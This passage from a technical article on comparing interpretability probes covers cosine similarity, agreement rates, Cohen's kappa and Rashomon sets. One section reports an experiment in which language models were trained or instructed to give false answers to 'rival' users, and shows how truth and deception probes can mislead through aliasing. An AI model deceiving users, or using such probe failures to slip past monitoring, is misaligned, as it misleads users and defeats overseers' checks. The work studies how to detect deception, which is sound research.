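The remaining empirical claim is that real activations meet the conditions. The scores were close enough to normal, and z was above 20 for every dataset tested. For Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33, z ranged from 88 to 478. However, these values come from the half of each dataset used to train the reference probe, and each half had at most a few thousand items, while each activation has 8,192 entries. With fewer items than dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate any labeling, so a large z is partly guaranteed.

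The relationship also held across eight combinations of model, layer and subject, including gender classification and standard language benchmarks. R² was 0.94 to 0.99 for the weighted cosine and 0.06 to 0.72 for the plain one. The relationship weakened when a condition failed. R² fell from 0.98 to 0.79 with a difference of means as the reference, and to 0.83 with the within-class covariance. Using only the variances of individual entries reduced it to 0.44, and to 0.002 on the language benchmarks.

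These failures make the weighted cosine less useful for predicting AUROC, but it is still the correlation between two probes' scores. When deciding whether two probes are copies, we shouldn't count a high weighted cosine and good transfer as two separate pieces of evidence, because they are largely the same evidence. Predicting AUROC this way also requires labels from the new task to fit the reference probe, and anyone with those labels could measure the AUROC directly.

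### Weights for reading and vectors for steering

Researchers often compare probe weights and steering vectors by cosine because both are lists of d numbers, but the numbers mean different things. Suppose we record the first entry of every activation in units 100 times smaller, so its values become 100 times larger. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so its first entry also becomes 100 times larger. A probe's first weight must become 100 times smaller to keep the scores the same. If both vectors were originally (1, 1), the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.02, even though steering by that vector still raises the probe's score by 2.

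Yao and colleagues prove that no fixed rule for turning weights into steering vectors works under every invertible change of coordinates, except one that always returns zero. Only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve the cosine similarity between a weight vector and a steering vector.

The covariance matrix Σ can convert a probe's weights into a change in activation, because it changes along with the coordinates. Multiplying the weights by Σ gives a vector proportional to the average change in activation that accompanies a higher score. In the first section's example, the variances were 4 and 1 and the corrected weights were (0.25, 1). Multiplying these weights by Σ gives (1, 1), which is the difference of means, so the two recipes now give the same direction. A difference of means is already a change in activation, even when researchers use it as a probe. Balp-Straffon and colleagues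 note this distinction between their three recipes, and it may explain part of the low cosines they found.

Even two steering vectors, which are the same kind of object, can be nearly orthogonal and have the same effect, as the previous section showed. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors built by different methods for the same purpose. Two versions of the difference of means had a cosine of 0.80 on Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 on Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 on Qwen-3.5 9B. Vectors found by optimization had absolute cosines of at most 0.04 with both versions on all three models, but had comparable effects on behavior.

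Proposition 9 of Garg and colleagues shows how far the direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that stores it. Suppose a model stores two features, with values z₁ and z₂, as the activation z₁(1, 0, 3, 0) + z₂(0, 1, 3, 0). The probe (1, 0, 0, 3) reads z₁ exactly and the probe (0, 1, 0, 3) reads z₂ exactly, because the fourth entry of the activation is always zero. Each probe has a cosine of only 0.1 with the vector that stores its feature. The two probes have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, even though they read different features.

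The general proof extends the same construction to many dimensions and allows small errors. It shows that a model with this geometry could still store a number of features that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided few are active at once. In the example, the weighted cosine is correctly 0 if z₁ and z₂ vary independently, because the two probes' scores are then uncorrelated.

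The proposition shows that the extreme case is possible, but two things make it less likely in practice. Garg and colleagues also prove that if no storage vector or probe is longer than γ, and reading errors stay below ε, the cosine between a feature's storage vector and its probe is at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the example, all four vectors have length √10, which allows a cosine as low as 0.1. With lengths close to 1, the two vectors must nearly coincide. In addition, a penalty on large weights would remove the 3 from the fourth entry of each probe, since that weight never affects a score.

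### Cosines across prompts and layers

Differences in the prompt can also lower a cosine. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements presented alone and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" The cosines between the two sets of probes were low in early and middle layers, and for simple factual statements the directions were almost orthogonal. Because the two prompts end with different punctuation, the researchers repeated the test with the same final character and got consistent results in the layers where truth probes work. Probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned, which suggests that asking for a judgment matters more than the exact wording.

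The probes transferred between prompts less uniformly than the cosines might suggest. On simple factual statements and their negations, they lost accuracy sharply only in certain layers. On statements that required counting, such as how many cities in a list are in Germany, they did worse on the new prompt throughout. A probe can therefore still work on the other prompt when the two directions are nearly orthogonal, and only a test on that prompt will show whether it does.

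Layer depth can itself affect the cosine, as the diverging directions in *The Truth Was Never Gone* suggested. The researchers fitted one probe only in contexts where the true answer was also the answer the model was supposed to give, and another in a mixture of contexts. The cosine between the two was 0.95 to 0.98 in the three shallower of six layers and 0.40 to 0.55 in the three deeper ones. The fitting labels were the same at every layer, so the first probe's data were always equally ambiguous between truth and the prescribed answer. Because the cosine changed while this ambiguity stayed the same, the researchers warn against using a cosine to measure it.

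### Checklist for comparing directions

1. Use the same layer, token position and prompt template for both probes. Avoid plain cosines inside attention heads, where Yao and colleagues show that a model's parameters can change the coordinates without changing its output.

2. Put both sets of weights on the same scale. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, fit logistic regression to standardized activations but compute the difference of means from raw ones. To convert a standardized weight to the raw scale, divide it by the standard deviation of that entry. With standard deviations of 10 and 1, the standardized weights (1, 1) become (0.1, 1). Comparing the two lists without converting them gives a cosine of 0.77 between a probe and itself.

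3. Match the strength of the weight penalty. Ying and colleagues found that sycophantic lying was less aligned with other kinds of truth in chat models than in the base models they came from. In two Qwen models, this difference appeared only when they used a stronger penalty.

4. Orient both probes so that a higher score means "true", using the same labeled statements. Keep the sign of the cosine after that, because an absolute value would hide a probe that gives reversed answers.

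5. Refit each probe on separate samples of its own data and report the cosine between the refits. This shows how low a cosine can fall through sampling noise alone.

6. Use the plain cosine to check whether a repeated search has returned nearly the same weights. For any other comparison, report the covariance-weighted cosine on inputs that neither probe was trained on, both overall and within the true and false classes, and name the dataset.

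## Comparing the predictions across inputs

Two probes with the same labeling give the same answers, so the most direct test is to run both on many inputs and count. The agreement rate is

agreement rate = (number of inputs on which both probes give the same answer) / (number of inputs)

Once both probes have the same orientation, comparing their predictions requires no true-or-false labels. It also takes little compute, because two probes that read the same layer and position can share a single run of the model on each text.

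The covariance-weighted cosine also compares predictions, but it measures the correlation between the probes' scores, and the same correlation can go with different numbers of matching answers. For example, two probes with a weighted cosine of 0.9 that each label half the inputs "true" agree on 95% of inputs if every score is +1 or −1, but on only about 86% if the scores are normally distributed. Anyone who plans to rely on the probes' answers should therefore measure directly how often they match.

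### Why 85% agreement can be no better than chance

Suppose two probes are each 92% accurate on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so each makes 80 errors. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If they never err on the same question, they disagree on 160 questions and agree on the other 840, or 84%, which is the lowest agreement possible at these accuracies. In general, probes with accuracies p and q agree on at least p + q − 1 of the questions and at most 1 − |p − q|.

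If two probes are each 92% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.92 × 0.92 of the questions and both are wrong on 0.08 × 0.08, so they agree on 85.3%. An agreement rate of about 85% can therefore result from the probes' accuracy alone.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this when they compared image classifiers with people. Their measure, error consistency, is a form of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists use to compare two raters:

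κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is how often the probes would agree if their errors were independent. A κ of 1 means that the probes make exactly the same errors, and a κ of 0 means that their errors overlap as much as expected by chance. For the two probes above, κ is (0.98 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853), or about 0.86, at 98% agreement and about 0 at 85% agreement.

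| Agreement rate | Errors in common, out of 80 | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0 | −0.09 |
| 85% | 5 | −0.02 |
| 90% | 30 | 0.32 |
| 95% | 55 | 0.66 |
| 98% | 70 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 80 | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ using a model in which the second probe copies the first probe's result, right or wrong, on some share of questions and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the two probes are equally accurate, κ is the share copied, so a κ of 0.86 corresponds to copying on 86% of questions.

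We can also apply Cohen's kappa to the answers themselves, which needs no labels. If each probe answers "true" half the time, the agreement expected by chance is 50%, and 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. This version counts agreement that comes from both probes being accurate, just as the total covariance did in the previous section. Error consistency corrects for this, but it requires enough labeled questions to estimate both accuracies.

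### When error consistency misleads

A κ above zero is weak evidence that two probes have found the same feature, because some questions are harder than others for any probe. Say 20% of the questions are hard, and each probe gets 60% of those right and all of the others. Both probes are then 92% accurate. Even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, they agree on 90.4% of all questions and κ is 0.35. Wrong labels in the test set also raise κ, because two good probes will both appear to make an error on every mislabeled question.

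Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. A 92% accurate probe and an 80% accurate probe can agree on at most 88% of questions, which limits κ to 0.52 even if the second probe gets wrong every question the first gets wrong. Klein and colleagues prove that κ is 0 if exactly one probe makes no errors. If neither makes any, κ is undefined.

κ is also unstable when the probes make very few errors. Two probes that are 99% accurate on 200 questions make two errors each. κ is 1 if they share both errors, 0.49 if they share one, and −0.01 if they share none. To measure this uncertainty, Klein and colleagues repeatedly draw a new sample from the original questions, with repeats allowed, and recompute κ. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, this interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 questions. For the example with 98% agreement on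 1,000 questions, it would run from roughly 0.80 to 0.92.

High error consistency is also limited evidence that two classifiers work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting algorithms can return identical lists through different steps. This limitation matters for the causal criterion but not for the labeling criterion.

### Agreement between CCS and PCA

An early comparison of truth probes' predictions, between contrast-consistent search (CCS) and principal component analysis (PCA), helped weaken the case for CCS. PCA does not use CCS's consistency requirement. It takes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations for each question, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and classifies each question by the sign of its difference along that direction.

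Farquhar and colleagues measured how often the two methods gave the same answer, averaging over ten CCS runs. In every case they tested, agreement was higher than expected from independent methods with the same accuracies. They concluded that the consistency requirement contributes little, and that their findings about CCS might also apply to future methods with different motivations.

The comparison supports the claim that CCS and PCA tend to find similar things, but it doesn't show that they find the same feature, or that the feature is truth. Agreement above the independent rate only means that κ is positive, which can happen because some inputs are hard for both probes. An average over ten runs can also hide variation in how closely each run matches PCA.

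Agreement is more informative when the probes are inaccurate. Two probes with 50% accuracy that agree on 90% of questions have a κ of 0.8, and the feature they share can't be truth. Probes trained without labels could agree because they share some other feature, since these methods often find whatever feature is most prominent, such as political leaning in the tests by Canavan and colleagues.

### Random and systematic disagreement

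Two probes can read the same feature and still disagree because of noise, so a κ near zero doesn't prove that they have found different features. Suppose each probe's score is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, plus its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. Each probe is then 92% accurate. Because their errors are independent, they agree on 85.3% of statements, which is the rate expected from their accuracies alone, so κ is 0.

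Averaging can show whether two probes disagree because of noise in their fits or because they learned different labelings. You can refit each probe on several separate samples of its own kind of training data, put the scores on a common scale, and average them within each group of refits. For linear probes, this is the same as averaging the weights and constants. If the disagreement came from noise, the two averaged probes will disagree less as you add refits to each group. If the probes learned different labelings, the disagreement will level off at the fraction of inputs on which those labelings differ.

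The table shows the expected disagreement given the noise described above. In the last column, one group reads popular opinion, which differs from truth on 5% of statements.

| Refits in each group | Both groups read truth | One reads truth, the other popular opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.0% |

The figures in the two columns are hard to tell apart with one probe in each group, but with four, one figure is more than ten times the other. Averaging works less well on real refits, because they share some of their noise. For example, if every probe in a group was trained on statements about geography, averaging will not remove a quirk that comes from that topic.

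PCA can be used similarly to compare the scores of a larger collection of probes. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) applied it to seven language models that scored the same texts for qualities such as integrity. If all seven measured one quality with independent errors, a single component should explain most of the variation. The first component explained 60% on average, which corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.53 between two models.

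A set of probes can have a large first principal component even if they haven't all found the same feature. Suppose we have ten exact copies of a truth probe and ten of a popular-opinion probe, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two kinds. The first component explains 95% of the variation in their predictions. The second explains the remaining 5% and separates the two kinds of probe perfectly. If the probes had all found one feature and differed only by independent noise, that 5% would be spread over many components.

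Rewording the statements can show whether two probes' disagreements depend on content. If the probes disagree on 150 of 1,000 statements and the disagreements fall at random, about 22 of the 150 would recur after rewording. If 120 recur, something about the content is causing them. Disagreements on statements close to both probes' cutoffs will also recur more often than chance, so it helps to check which probe classifies each statement as true. On a borderline statement, this may vary between wordings, whereas with a systematic difference it is usually the same probe each time. The text around the statement should stay the same, because Poulis and colleagues found that adding a question before it can alter a truth direction.

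Disagreements concentrated in one topic also suggest a systematic difference between the probes. Suppose two probes disagree on 50 of 1,000 statements, and the statements are divided equally among ten topics. Chance would put about five disagreements in each topic. If 40 are about medicine, the probes agree on 95% of all statements but only 60% of the medical ones. Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar split among CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Almost half gave wrong answers on texts about companies but did well on other topics. Some topics will look uneven by chance when many are checked, so a suspicious topic needs a second test on new statements.

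Overall agreement can hide large differences between kinds of input. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two classifiers that judged whether a model's written reasoning was faithful after the model had received various kinds of hint. The classifiers agreed on 73.1% of 10,276 cases, but κ ranged from 0.06 for sycophancy hints to 0.42 for hints about the grader. Raw agreement also put some categories in the wrong order. It was higher for "unethical" hints than for grader hints (82.3% against 80.8%), but κ was lower (0.35 against 0.42).

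The same study used McNemar's test, which compares the number of cases where only the first classifier answers "yes" with the number where only the second does. The results imply that the same classifier answered "yes" in nearly all of the roughly 885 disagreements about sycophancy hints. Truth probes can show such a one-sided pattern just because their constants b differ. Two probes with identical weights rank every statement the same way, but the one with the higher constant answers "true" more often. Adjusting the cutoffs so that both probes answer "true" equally often, then recounting the disagreements, checks for this explanation before the pattern is treated as a sign of two features.

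### Choosing the inputs

The rate at which two probes agree can differ greatly from one set of inputs to another. *Rashomon Alignment* (Santos, van der Putten and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two classifiers on points in a plane that are both 94% accurate on the test data but agree on only 45% of the whole area. In the paper's experiments with pairs of decision trees on 92 datasets, several pairs agreed on more than 80% of the test data but less than 30% of points drawn evenly from the full range of inputs.

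Santos and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on evenly drawn points as well as on real data, because this can reveal problems that would appear if the data changed. For linear probes, this measure has mostly the same problem as the plain cosine. If points are spread evenly in all directions and both cutoffs pass through the center, two probes at an angle of θ degrees disagree on θ/180 of the points. Any two orthogonal probes therefore agree on 50% of them. This includes the twenty probes in the earlier toy case, even though they give identical answers on every activation that occurs there. Most evenly drawn points in a space of thousands of dimensions are unlike any activation that a text would produce, so it is better to vary the texts.

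The most useful texts are separating inputs, where the features a probe might have found would give different answers. If those features are truth and popular opinion, the separating inputs are statements that most people get wrong. A perfect truth probe and a perfect popular-opinion probe would agree on 97% of a 1,000-statement test set if it contained 30 such statements, but on only 50% if it contained 500. Reporting the agreement rate on separating inputs alone avoids this dependence on the makeup of the test set.

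If the test set has no separating inputs, the two labels are identical on it, so agreement between the probes is no evidence about which label either one learned. This problem, called aliasing, affects fitting as well as testing.

### The ally and rival game

Dylan Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026) examines a case where the aliasing is complete. A language model plays a game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It replies with one of two letters. The letters and their meanings change in the prompt on every trial, so no letter always stands for the same value.

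With an ally, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so fitting a probe to ally trials gives the same probe whether the labels are truth or the prescribed answer. With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, so if this probe has an AUROC of 0.2 for truth on rival trials, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.8.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B on the game by reinforcement learning, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. He then fitted two logistic regression probes for the true value at the final layer, one on ally trials only and the other on a mixture of ally trials and rival trials, where the prescribed answer differs from the truth. On new rival trials, the probe fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs, which means it ranked the trials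 almost perfectly backward. The probe fitted on the mixture scored 1.000 in all three runs.

Other models gave the following results.

| Model trained on the game | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted AUROC | Mixed-fitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, different rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
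| Llama-3.1-8B, original settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed-fitted probe shows that the information was still present in Gemma, although someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it. The last two rows show that a probe can still work despite aliasing. These two models gave every rival the same answer whatever the true value, so about half of those answers were false, yet their ally-fitted probes still tracked the truth fairly well. The fitting data fit both meanings, and which one a probe tracked varied from model to model.

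In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained on the game, written instructions to deceive rivals, in 15 wordings. He fitted one probe to ally trials under a reference wording and kept it fixed, then fitted a new probe to ally trials under each of the other 14 wordings. For one of those wordings, the fixed probe and the new probe were both perfectly accurate on ally trials not used to fit either one. On the same rival trials, however, the fixed probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080.

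Both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, so they agreed on all of them. Anyone who compared the probes only on those trials would have concluded that they had found the same feature. Error consistency would not have helped, because it is undefined when neither probe makes an error.

The new probes also gave a misleading picture of the model. Their rival AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 across 14 wordings, as if some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth, while the fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same wordings. Two wordings led to false answers at nearly the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but their new probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. However, a fixed probe can do worse than new ones on a different task. When a mixed-fitted probe for Gemma was applied to another task without refitting, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although new probes could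 reach 1.000 there.

In the comparison between ally-fitted and mixed-fitted probes, the mixed-fitted probe was trained on 700 examples and the ally-fitted one on about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. The results therefore show that a linear probe can recover the true value, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. This matters less for the two Llama probes, since both were trained on ally trials alone.

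The prompt also states the secret bit, so a probe may just be reading a stored copy of the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu used prompts from which the model had to work out the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a version of Gemma that was told to deceive but not trained on the game, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. But no model both worked out the bit and deceived rivals reliably, so the near-zero AUROCs come only from games with a stated bit.

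Fitting on mixed trials also requires labeled examples of deception, which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving. Comparing two existing probes is easier because it requires rival trials but no labels. You can see whether the probes disagree without knowing which one is right.

Researchers can estimate the amount of aliasing before they fit any probe. Many deception probes learn to distinguish runs with an honest instruction from runs with a deceptive one, and the hope is that they detect lying. On questions where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, with equal numbers of both kinds of run, the labels "deceptive instruction" and "the model lied" coincide at a rate of

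γ = ½[(1 − h) + d]

where h is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and d is how often it lies under the deceptive one. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% and 68.8% of the time, which gives γ = 0.785, so about a fifth of the cases could separate the labels. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions perfectly. Its γ was 1, and no number of such cases could show whether a probe had learned to detect the instruction or the lie.

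### How many inputs to use

If two probes disagree on a share δ of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n random inputs is (1 − δ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − δ), which for small δ is about

n ≈ 3/δ

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, we need to test about 300 inputs if the probes disagree on 1% of inputs, and about 3,000 if they disagree on 0.1%. Conversely, if the probes agree on all of 3,000 inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 0.1% of inputs of that kind.

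Agreement on a sample of inputs shows only that two probes are likely to agree on further inputs of the same kind. The fixed and new Llama probes agreed on roughly 150 held-out ally trials, which limits their disagreement on further ally trials to about 2% but sets no limit for rival trials.

One disagreement shows that two labelings differ, but not whether the difference is random or systematic. Jayabahu uses 25 cases as a minimum for each group in an analysis, but warns that even this doesn't guarantee a reliable result. If the probes disagree at a rate δ, collecting 25 disagreements takes about 25/δ inputs on average, or 2,500 when δ is 1%.

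Using separating inputs greatly reduces the number of statements needed. If popular errors make up 3% of statements, a random sample needs about 100 statements for a 95% chance of including one. If they make up half the set, five statements are enough. But building such a set requires a guess about what the two probes might be tracking. Without a guess, a researcher can run both probes on a large collection of unlabeled text and read the cases where they differ, or train new probes specifically to disagree.

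## Searching equally good probes for hidden disagreement

Two probes that agree on every input tested may belong to a much larger group of equally accurate probes, some of which would give different answers. Training a few more probes the same way won't reliably find these, because logistic regression returns essentially the same weights every time and CCS tends to pick up whichever feature is most prominent. A researcher can instead define the whole group and search it for the probe that disagrees most.

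### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call this group the Rashomon set. For a class of models H, a loss L and a tolerance ε, it contains every model whose loss is within ε of the loss of the best model, h*:

R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Leo Breiman brought it into statistics in 2001. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) describes an experiment in which he trained a neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

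Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the Rashomon set make conflicting predictions for the same input. Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures of it in 2020, both relative to a chosen base model. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set makes a different prediction from the base model. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single model's predictions differ from the base model's.

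Suppose four probes are within tolerance on the fitting data and give these answers on ten new inputs:

| Probe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | T | T | F | T | F | F | T | F | T | F |
| B | T | T | F | T | F | F | T | F | T | F |
| C | T | T | T | T | F | F | T | T | T | F |
| D | T | T | T | T | T | F | T | F | F | F |

Anyone who compared only A and B would find perfect agreement. With A as the base, C differs from it on inputs 3 and 8, and D differs from it on inputs 3, 5 and 9. The ambiguity is 40%, because four of the ten answers depend on the choice of probe. The discrepancy is 30%, because replacing A with another probe changes at most three of the ten answers. Finding more members of the set can raise either number but can't lower it.

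Both measures count a change in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 as a full contradiction. Hsu and Calmon's alternative, Rashomon capacity, uses the probabilities themselves. For one input x, it is 2^C, where

C = max over P, min over q, of the average KL(h(x) ‖ q)

Here P is a set of weights on the models, q is a central probability distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question, the capacity ranges from 1, if all models give the same probability, to 2, if one is certain of "true" and another of "false". It depends only on the highest and lowest probabilities the models give. If these are 0.95 and 0.05 on input 3, the capacity is 1.64. If they are 0.51 and 0.49 on input 8, it is 1.0002, so the conflict on that input is negligible.

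A Rashomon set of linear probes usually contains infinitely many weight vectors, but these can label a finite set of inputs in only finitely many ways. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) therefore treats two models as equivalent if they give the same answer on every input in a chosen unlabeled set. This is the same labeling criterion as before, and under it the table contains three candidates.

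### Why linear probes can differ so much

A linear probe's weights can change greatly with almost no effect on its loss. Take labels y of +1 and −1 and the squared loss, the average of (w·x − y)². The constant b can be one of the weights if every activation has an extra entry equal to 1. Let ŵ be the best weights and write any other weights as w = ŵ + d. Then for each input

(w·x − y)² = (ŵ·x − y)² + 2(d·x)(ŵ·x − y) + (d·x)²

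The middle term averages to zero. Otherwise, a small step along d or −d would reduce the loss, and ŵ would not be the best. The average of the last term is dᵀMd, where M is the second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ. This gives

L(w) − L(ŵ) = (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ)

The Rashomon set is therefore an ellipsoid around ŵ, and it is longest in the directions along which the fitting inputs vary least.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, and one entry of the activation has mean zero and variance 0.0001. Changing the probe's weight on that entry by δ adds 0.0001δ² to the loss, so the weight can move by 10. Because the entry's standard deviation is 0.01, this shift typically changes scores on the fitting data by 0.1, which is too little to flip the sign of a score near +1 or −1. If the entry's variance rises to 1 on new inputs, the same shift typically changes scores by 10. If ŵ still scores every new input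 at +1 or −1, and the entry is normally distributed and independent of those scores, ŵ and the shifted probe disagree on 46% of the new inputs. Their covariance-weighted cosine is 0.995 on the fitting data and 0.10 on the new data.

Variance can change this much when two features coincide in the fitting data. In the earlier three-coordinate example with aliasing, the entries for truth and popular opinion are always equal on the fitting data, so their difference has no variance there. Moving all the weight from truth to popular opinion therefore does not increase the probe's loss on that data.

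A few separating inputs in the fitting data change this. If truth and popular opinion differ on a share π of fitting statements, moving a fraction t of the weight from the first entry to the second adds 4πt² to the loss. The probe's answers begin to follow popular opinion when t passes one half, where the added loss is π. At a tolerance of 0.01, the Rashomon set therefore contains probes that follow popular opinion if truth and popular opinion differ on less than 1% of the fitting statements. If they differ on 5%, no probe in the set that uses only these two entries follows popular opinion.

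The problem is worse when there are more dimensions than fitting statements. With 8,192 dimensions and 2,000 statements, the weights can move any distance in at least 6,192 independent directions without changing the score of any fitting statement. A penalty on large weights limits this movement. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) gives the formula for ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared length of w to the squared loss. In the notation used here, a penalty of λ‖w‖² replaces M with M + λI, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0.01, the largest shift in the example falls from 10 to about 1. The penalty excludes probes with large weights whether or not they track truth, so a narrower set doesn't mean that the data were enough to identify the right probe.

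### Logistic regression and CCS

For logistic regression, the excess loss is not exactly quadratic, but it has a quadratic upper bound. The second derivative of the loss along d is the average of p(1 − p)(d·x)², where p is the predicted probability. Since p(1 − p) is never above 1/4, integrating twice from the minimum gives

L(w) − L(ŵ) ≤ dᵀMd / 8

With the same tolerance and variance as before, the weight can move by at least 28, although a tolerance of 0.01 means something different for each loss. Confident probes often allow more movement, because p(1 − p) is only 0.02 at p = 0.98. If a linear probe can separate the fitting statements perfectly and there is no penalty, no best ŵ exists, because scaling up the weights of a separating probe keeps reducing the loss toward zero. The Rashomon set is then unbounded. Adding a penalty restores a unique best probe and bounds the set.

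The CCS loss depends on the weights only through the scores of the two texts in each pair, so the weights can again change a lot along directions in which those texts barely vary, with little effect on the loss. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so changing a score by 0.1 changes the probability by at most 0.025. But the full Rashomon set for CCS isn't a single ellipsoid, because it can also contain reversed probes and probes for different features, such as Alice's opinion. The quadratic formula describes at most the neighborhood of one solution, so a search for other CCS probes should start from many points.

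### Underspecification in larger models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that this problem affects many kinds of model. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues repeated training with small changes, such as a new random seed, and then tested the resulting models on unusual inputs.

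Their study of genetic predictors is the closest analogue to linear probes. Many genetic variants are almost perfectly correlated with their neighbors, so a predictor can use any one variant from a cluster. The researchers built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants. All performed similarly on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so performance on British data was a poor guide to which predictors would transfer.

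They also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in unusual settings. Average accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26%, so much of that disagreement could come from independent errors. However, the classifiers' accuracies on ObjectNet varied more than randomly distributed errors would explain (p = 0.002), which is better evidence of systematic differences.

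In a third experiment, 100 versions of the language model BERT rated how similar two sentences were. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also measured how much closer each version placed an occupation to "a woman" than to "a man". The correlation between this measure and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so versions with similar test performance relied on gender to very different degrees.

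D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that repeated training explores only part of the Rashomon set. Later researchers developed better measures of disagreement and methods that search for it directly. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) found 80 papers focused on the subject. They recommend a broader definition of the Rashomon set, in which models must be similar on several measures at once, each with its own tolerance. For truth probes, the measures could include accuracy on each topic and on negated statements.

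### Same answers from different evidence

Models can also agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the input. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied this by training groups of 100 neural networks on each of five datasets. In some groups only the starting weights varied, and in others only the order of the data or the units randomly switched off during training. They used four standard attribution methods to compare which input features contributed most when two networks gave the same answer to the same input.

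Networks with different starting weights generally shared fewer of their most important features than networks that differed only in data order. The effect was clearer on tabular data than on images. On the tabular data, different starting weights also tended to produce smaller Rashomon sets (sets of near-optimal models), but the models in them disagreed more. The number of near-optimal models is therefore a poor guide to how much their answers vary.

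Apicella and colleagues point out that attribution methods don't establish how a network computes its answer. Two linear probes can also use different evidence just because the network encodes the same information redundantly. Comparing the probes' attributions is still useful because it suggests where to look for disagreement. If one probe relies on entries that respond to the topic and the other on entries that respond to the wording, a researcher can write statements that vary the topic and wording separately.

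### The search

This method trains a new probe to give answers that differ as much as possible from the first probe's while keeping its loss within the tolerance. It requires labeled data for fitting and unlabeled target inputs that resemble those the probe will be used on.

1. Fit the first probe and record its loss on labeled statements held out from fitting.
2. Fix the tolerance ε, and set aside half of the target inputs.
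3. Train a second probe to minimize its loss on the fitting data plus α times its agreement with the first probe on the remaining target inputs.
4. Increase α until the second probe's held-out loss exceeds the first probe's by more than ε, and keep the last probe within the limit.
5. Count how often the two probes disagree on the target inputs set aside in step 2.
6. Repeat from other starting points, penalizing agreement with every probe already found.
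7. Label some of the disputed inputs, if anyone can, to find out which probe is right.

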